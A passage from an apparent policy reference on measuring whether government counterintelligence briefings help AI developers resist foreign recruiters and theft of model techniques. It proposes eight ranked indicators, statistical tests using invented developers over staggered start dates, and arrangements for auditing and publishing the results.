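Public records don't show which developers the agencies have briefed about recruiters, who attended, what employees reported afterwards or how the agencies responded. Congress could ask for the agencies' logs. A researcher could also ask each developer, since there are few of them. A company could give the date of its last briefing and the share of people with access to its model weights who attended, without revealing anything about a particular threat.

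## Indicators that could show an effect at AI developers

The effect of outreach on AI developers is hard to measure, mainly because there are so few of them. An agency that briefs cleared contractors could compare hundreds of companies, but the senators' letter of April 2026 went to only nine developers. In such a small group, one unusual company could decide the result.

Counting thefts won't help much either. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of losing something important in a given year, and outreach would cut that to 10%. The chance that all five get through the year without a loss would be 33% without outreach (0.8^5) and 59% with it (0.9^5). A year without losses would be weak evidence that outreach worked, because it would be less than twice as likely with effective outreach as without it.

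A single theft could still be very damaging. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They warn that a rival who stole the techniques could save years of work. An employee could explain some of the techniques in a few sentences, so a theft might leave no trace in computer logs.

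OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and much of the world's best AI talent comes from China, according to Mint. Wrongful suspicion, and the silence it can cause, could therefore be especially harmful at these companies.

Reporting is mostly voluntary, and experience with hacking suggests that voluntary reporting is often patchy. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) examined how the government shares cyber threat information with companies that run essential services such as power and water. Nine of the 14 federal agencies in the study named limited voluntary sharing as a challenge, and CISA officials said they received very few reports through the system they run for this purpose.

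Security at AI developers is also changing for reasons unrelated to outreach. The companies have added thousands of employees and teach them about spies. The White House's June 2026 memorandum offers willing companies several kinds of help at once, including joint exercises to test AI systems for weaknesses. In September, six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If a developer's security improves in 2027, any of these changes could be the reason.

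### Eight indicators

GAO has published general advice on choosing performance measures. *Tax Administration* (2002) assessed 53 measures that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used during the tax-filing season. It checked, among other things, whether each measure's formula matched its name, whether it had a numerical target, whether staff could manipulate it, and whether it told managers anything that the other measures didn't. GAO also thought agencies should limit themselves to "the vital few" measures.

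The table lists eight indicators for outreach to AI developers. They are this reference's own proposal, not an official standard.

| Rank | Indicator and formula | Who holds the data | How people could game it | What would count against the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Useful replies: reports that got a government reply within 14 days that changed what the firm did ÷ all reports from the firm | The FBI has the dates, and the firm knows what it did | Agents send quick but empty acknowledgements, or firms politely call every reply useful | The share stays flat or falls |
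| 2 | Approaches already reported: approaches the firm had reported before the government told it about them ÷ all approaches the government found through its own sources | The FBI and intelligence agencies | Officials include approaches they first heard about from the firm | The share doesn't rise, or rises just as much at firms without a briefing |
| 3 | Delay: median number of days from the first message to the report reaching the government | The firm has the first date and the FBI has the second | The firm counts from the second message or doesn't report old approaches | The delay doesn't fall for approaches made after the briefing |
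| 4 | Measures adopted: recommended measures in place within 60 days ÷ recommended measures that were missing before | The firm | Officials recommend what the firm was about to do anyway, or the firm changes its rules only on paper | Firms still waiting for a briefing adopt just as many |
| 5 | Exercise result: share of briefed staff who report a fake recruiter − share of unbriefed staff who do | An outside evaluator | Managers warn staff, or the evaluator uses obvious fakes | The difference is close to zero, or reports of genuine recruiters rise just as much |
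| 6 | Yield: reports that investigators judge to involve a likely foreign attempt ÷ all reports | The FBI | Analysts loosen the definition, or firms hold back doubtful reports | Yield and the number of likely attempts both fall, with no sign of fewer approaches |
| 7 | Coverage: people with access to model weights who attended a briefing ÷ all people with that access | The firm | The firm leaves contractors off the list or counts people who only opened a video | Most of these people still haven't had a briefing after a year |
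| Not ranked | Wrongful suspicion: a national-origin group's share of the people investigated and cleared ÷ its share of staff | The firm and the FBI | Managers don't record informal inquiries, or leave cases open so that nobody counts as cleared | The ratio rises after briefings |

The indicators are ranked by how much still has to go right before a loss is prevented. Once a firm has acted on a useful reply, the only remaining step is for the attempt to fail, whereas almost every step remains when an engineer has only attended a briefing. Wrongful suspicion is unranked because it measures harm, but a programme that did badly on it would need changing even if every other indicator improved.

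Adopted measures rank fourth because an evaluator can't tell whether a spy would ever have run into a new rule. They could arguably rank first, since a limit on copying could prevent a theft that nobody notices or reports. Exercises test what people do, but they use invented approaches, so they rank below evidence about real ones.

The highest-ranked indicators usually have the least data. If the government knows of only three approaches to a developer in a year, the share of them already reported can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Coverage is much easier to measure precisely, but it is the furthest from a prevented loss. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2023) recommends using several sources of evidence and linking long-term aims to near-term goals with targets and deadlines. For example, an agency that ultimately wants fewer thefts could aim to raise coverage from 15% to 60% by December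 2027.

Such goals can easily revert to counting outputs, as GAO's own example shows. GAO praises the Food and Drug Administration for aiming to produce five technical reports and publications a year from its research on drug manufacturing. That goal is clear and measurable, but the agency could meet it without any factory changing how it makes drugs.

### Details that change what the indicators mean

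Coverage can rise without another briefing. In 2024 RAND advised developers to reduce the number of people with access to model weights. If the developer in the earlier example, with 60 of 400 people briefed, cut access to 150 people, including all 60, coverage would rise from 15% to 40%. The company would probably be safer, but the outreach would not have improved. An evaluator should therefore publish, or at least record, the number of people briefed and the number with access, as well as the percentage.

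Coverage, the share of people with access who have been briefed, can fall as staff turn over. If all 400 people with access attend a briefing in January, and a quarter of them are replaced during the year by people who haven't been briefed, coverage falls to 75% by December. AI developers hire quickly and their staff often move to competitors, so a yearly briefing may miss many newcomers.

Spies also want to reach people without access to the weights. The engineer in the earlier example knew how to keep long training runs going and might never have needed to open the weights. A developer could keep a second list of people who know its most valuable training methods and calculate coverage for them separately.

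The delay indicator can be misleading if it leaves out approaches that nobody reported. GAO found a similar flaw at the IRS, which measured how quickly callers reached staff but left out people who heard a busy signal or hung up. As a result, managers could have concluded that service was much better than it was.

For example, a developer's staff might report four approaches in a year, after delays of 2, 3, 5 and 9 days. The median delay is 4 days. The next year they report four similar approaches just as fast, plus four that they would previously have kept to themselves, after 20, 25, 30 and 40 days. The median rises to 14.5 days, even though staff reported twice as many approaches. The evaluator should therefore show the number of reports next to the median, and be wary of calling a longer delay a failure if that number has risen.

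The share of approaches already reported avoids this problem because the government's list also includes approaches that the firm never mentioned. This measure uses only the first step of the two-list estimate and does not try to estimate how many approaches nobody detected.

The fourth indicator requires someone to decide which measures to recommend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide a useful starting point. They drew on 20 experts in AI and security, who gave the highest priority to human intelligence threats, such as a spy who befriends or bribes an employee. They also described five levels of security. The second level includes training staff to protect sensitive information and formal procedures for departing employees. The third adds screening of new hires and spot checks, and the fourth adds rules on international travel and on reporting personal relationships.

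A 60-day list should include only what a company could reasonably do in 60 days. A new procedure for departing employees would qualify, but shielding a building against electronic eavesdropping would not. Officials should write the list before they learn what the company already plans to do.

Adopting more measures is not always better. The experts disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worth the harm to productivity and collaboration, and the researchers wrote that their framework was not a compliance regime. A company that considers a burdensome measure and declines it for a good reason has responded to the briefing, so the evaluator should record the reason rather than mark a failure. Relationship reporting could raise the score for measures adopted while making employees with relatives abroad feel like suspects.

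The first indicator measures the government's performance as much as the companies'. One organisation told GAO that the FBI briefed it on a cyber threat about five months after the threat was identified. Such delays could get worse if the FBI's counterintelligence squads are as short-staffed as reported.

Successful outreach could slow the replies. If an office can investigate ten reports a month and a good briefing raises the number it receives from 8 to 20, then ten go unanswered each month. The companies may then conclude that reporting is pointless. An evaluator who looked only at the number of reports would count the increase as a success and miss that the programme was starting to fail.

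The list of indicators leaves out arrests. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau under his leadership had arrested more spies from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea than ever before, according to NPR's *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (2026), but NPR could not verify this. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told NPR she would rather know how many people an investigation had forced out of the country and how many networks it had exposed and stopped. These measure counterintelligence better than arrests do, but such events will be rare at a handful of companies, and a briefing may not have contributed to them.

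The number of employees wrongly suspected is also small. Suppose employees born in China make up 30% of a developer's staff, and four of the five people it investigates and clears in a year belong to that group. The group's share of cleared employees is then 2.7 times its share of staff (80% ÷ 30%). If investigators had picked people without regard to origin, at least four of the five would belong to the group only about 3% of the time. That doesn't prove bias, because foreign services may approach these employees more often, and some may have been investigated after reporting an approach themselves. The company should count such self-reported cases separately from cases reported by a colleague.

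### Five invented developers over two years

Suppose an agency offers a tailored counterintelligence programme to five AI developers, and its main indicator is the median delay between an approach and the report of it. The agency could start the programme at all five in January 2028 and compare that year with 2027. Suppose the delay then falls at every company, while the number of reports from each stays about the same.

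If outreach had no effect and each firm were independently as likely to improve as to worsen, the probability that all five would improve is 1/32 (0.5^5), or about 3%. The probability that at least four would improve is 6/32, or about 19%, because there are five outcomes in which one firm worsens and one in which none does. Four out of five is therefore weak evidence. Even five out of five narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test, which also counts the equally unlikely result that all five worsen, for a total probability of 2/32, or 6.25%.

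That calculation assumes that each of the five firms had a 50% chance of improving without outreach, independently of the others. Either assumption could be wrong. The firms might all have been likely to improve anyway, for example because they were hiring more security staff. If each had an 80% chance of improving without outreach, all five would do so 33% of the time. The firms might also have reacted to the same event, such as a much-publicised arrest that led staff at every developer to report strange messages faster. In that case, the five improvements would count as one piece of evidence.

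So five out of five can be good evidence that something changed, but not that the briefings caused the change. Studying more companies would reduce the role of chance but would not rule out other causes, since an arrest could alarm staff at 50 companies as easily as at five.

Staggered start dates help much more. Suppose a small team needs three months to prepare the programme for each developer, so it has to start with one developer at a time. The agency draws lots to set the order. All five developers still get specific warnings and general advice immediately. The table shows the median delay in days for each quarter, with quarters 1 to 4 in 2027 and 5 to 8 in 2028.

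| Developer | Programme starts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Quarter 3 | 30 | 31 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Birch | Quarter 4 | 24 | 23 | 24 | 14 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Cedar | Quarter 5 | 41 | 39 | 40 | 40 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| Dogwood | Quarter 6 | 28 | 29 | 27 | 28 | 24 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Elm | Quarter 7 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 35 | 31 | 30 | 21 | 20 |

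Each company's largest fall comes in the quarter when its own programme starts. The five companies could have been drawn by lot in 120 different orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). If the programme had no effect, the chance of the order matching all five falls would be 1 in 120. A general scare could not easily explain the pattern, because it would affect all the companies in the same quarter.

In this example, an arrest at the start of quarter 5 made staff everywhere more alert, and the delay fell by four days at Dogwood and Elm, where the programme had not yet started. Cedar's delay fell by 14 days that quarter. About four days of that fall would probably have happened without the programme, so the programme reduced the delay there by about ten days.

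Real data would be messier, and a partial match would be much less convincing, because at least three of the five falls would line up with the start dates by chance about 9% of the time (11 ÷ 120). A quarter's median might also come from only three or four reports. And if an engineer moved from Alder to Elm and told her new colleagues what she had learned, Elm's delay could fall early and make the programme look less effective.

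The evaluator should also track something that a larger security budget might change but briefings about recruiters should barely affect, such as how quickly a company closes accounts it suspects of distilling its models.

Suppose Cedar starts closing these accounts in 8 days instead of 20 in the same quarter that its programme begins, while the other four companies show no such change when theirs begin. Cedar has probably strengthened its security overall, so the evaluator should leave it out of the main test. A perfect match among the remaining four would happen by chance once in 24 times (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or about 4%. Leaving Cedar out weakens the evidence, but it avoids crediting the programme with a change that probably had another cause.

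The rules for leaving out a company have to be in writing before the results arrive, or an official could drop any company that didn't fit the expected pattern. The agency should give an independent auditor a dated statement of those rules, the main indicator, the size and timing of the expected change, and the result that would count as failure. Here the agency might predict that the delay will fall by at least seven days at each company in the quarter when the programme starts.

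Without such a statement, officials may be tempted to change the target. The IRS once aimed for 42 million electronic tax returns, then lowered the target to 40 million when midyear data suggested it would miss the original. GAO objected that this could distort assessments of the agency's performance.

A written prediction also keeps officials from picking the best result afterwards. Suppose they test the seven ranked indicators at five companies and no indicator has really changed. If the indicators moved independently, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one would appear to improve at all five companies by chance (1 − (31/32)^7). With 30 indicators, the chance would be about 61%.

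### Who should collect and check the data

Neither the FBI nor the developers should evaluate their own work. Each developer's security team is best placed to record who attended, which measures are in place, and when an approach began. The FBI should record when a report arrived, how it replied, and whether investigators considered the approach a likely foreign attempt. An outside evaluator should run the exercises and give the FBI and the developers only the totals.

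An independent auditor then has to match the two sets of records. Calculating the share of approaches already reported, for example, requires both the government's classified list and each company's reports. The company must not see the list, and the government doesn't need the names of every employee who answered a job offer. A small team from the Justice Department's inspector general or GAO may be the best choice, since both offices already audit the FBI. The companies would have to agree to give the team their records.

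The accord of September 2026 might provide auditors who could measure effects at the companies. It calls for each signatory to have an internal control team, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee to make sure problems are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). However, those controls are meant to monitor what AI models can do and whether they behave as intended, so the auditors may not look at foreign recruitment. The accord also has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, so a developer could choose an auditor who never checks for foreign recruitment.

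It would also leave gaps. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, but Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, which all received the senators' letter, did not. An agency that wanted the same checks everywhere would need separate agreements with those four.

The auditor for wrongful suspicion needs to be especially independent, because neither the company nor the FBI has much reason to look for innocent people it has harmed. Employees should be able to contact this auditor without going through their managers. The company should also keep records of national origin separate from its security files, so that investigators cannot use those records to choose suspects.

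### What the government could publish

A foreign service knows how many approaches it has made. Suppose it made 40 approaches to AI developers last year, and the FBI publicly reports finding 25 through its own sources. If no other service was involved, the foreign service then knows that those sources missed at least 15. If the FBI also breaks the figure down by method, the service learns which methods to use more often. The numbers behind the second indicator should therefore stay classified.

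A percentage on its own reveals less, but with so few companies it can still reveal attendance at one of them. Suppose five developers each have 100 people with access to model weights, and the government publishes that 60% of all 500 have attended a briefing. Someone who knows that 70, 65, 80 and 75 people attended at four of the companies can work out that only 10 attended at the fifth, which would be useful to a foreign recruiter.

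The government could instead publish a range, such as "between half and three-quarters". The fifth company's figure could then be anything from 0 to 85, so the recruiter would learn little. The government could also wait a year and publish whether each main prediction came true, without the underlying numbers. It could give the full results to the congressional intelligence committees and give each company its own.

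Publishing the method and predictions poses less of a risk. If officials publish the formulas and the criteria for failure in advance, outsiders can later check that the agency answered the question it set itself. Officials should keep the start dates secret until the programme ends, since a recruiter could otherwise target the developer scheduled to receive outreach last.

Figures on wrongful suspicion should be as public as possible, but publishing a figure based on five cases at one company could identify the people involved. Pooling figures from several companies over two or three years would be safer. If even the pooled numbers are too small to publish, the auditor should still tell the board and the intelligence committees whether the ratio has risen.

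### Why companies and officials might refuse

A developer may have several reasons not to share its records. OpenAI and Anthropic hope to go public at valuations of more than $1 trillion each, and a list of approaches by foreign spies could worry investors or help someone suing the company. Security staff may fear that a low score will lead to new rules. Employees born abroad may object to any study that records where they come from, even one meant to protect them.

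Existing law may not reassure companies much. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was originally due to expire in September 2025, encourages companies to share technical signs of hacking and defenses against it. GAO (2025) concluded that policies under the law had helped. But the law might not cover a recruiter's friendly message, which may contain no "malicious attempts to compromise a system". A written agreement could cover such messages, limit who sees the data, and promise that regulators won't use it to punish the company.

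Companies may be more willing to take part if they get something in return. The auditor could tell each developer in confidence how its results compare with the average. The FBI could also promise to reply to every report within 14 days, which would be worth doing even without an evaluation.

Every refusal weakens the test. If only three of the five developers take part, all three would improve by chance one time in eight. Even a perfect match between the falls in delay and the start dates would happen by chance one time in six. The companies that refuse may also have the weakest security, which would make the results from the others look too good.

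Government officials may also resist measurement. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, agreed with GAO's finding about measuring outcomes of the government's information sharing but disagreed with the recommendation. GAO kept it, arguing that without it officials could not judge how effective their efforts were. An agency that promises to measure its outreach but sets no written formula or deadline may be taking a similar position.

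### A few indicators or a full scorecard

A scorecard with dozens of measures has some advantages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could steal a developer's techniques, and their third security level alone adds 37 measures. The eight indicators could miss many of these weaknesses. A narrow set also encourages companies to focus on what the evaluator counts. For example, a developer might train everyone with access to its weights but forget former employees, whom a recruiter could also approach.

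A full scorecard is a poor way to test outreach. Most of its entries would cover things like software updates and network design, which a talk about recruiters should barely affect. More entries also make it more likely that one will improve by chance. Collecting the data could discourage smaller developers from taking part, and officials may not use it. In GAO's 2020 survey of federal managers, nearly all had some kind of evidence about their programmes, but only about half to two-thirds of those who had it reported using it in various kinds of decisions.

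A sensible compromise is for each developer to keep a detailed scorecard for its own security team, while the evaluator collects the eight indicators and chooses one in advance as the main test. The other seven can help explain the result. If the delay doesn't fall, for instance, low coverage would suggest that the programme never reached the right people, while high coverage with a poor exercise result would suggest that it reached them but they learned little from it.

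If a developer will provide only three indicators, the best choices are probably the share of approaches already reported, the measures adopted within 60 days, and wrongful suspicion. The first is the best evidence about real approaches, even if there are few of them. The second gives results sooner and covers protection that doesn't depend on anyone reporting a spy. The third would show whether the programme was harming innocent employees while achieving these improvements.
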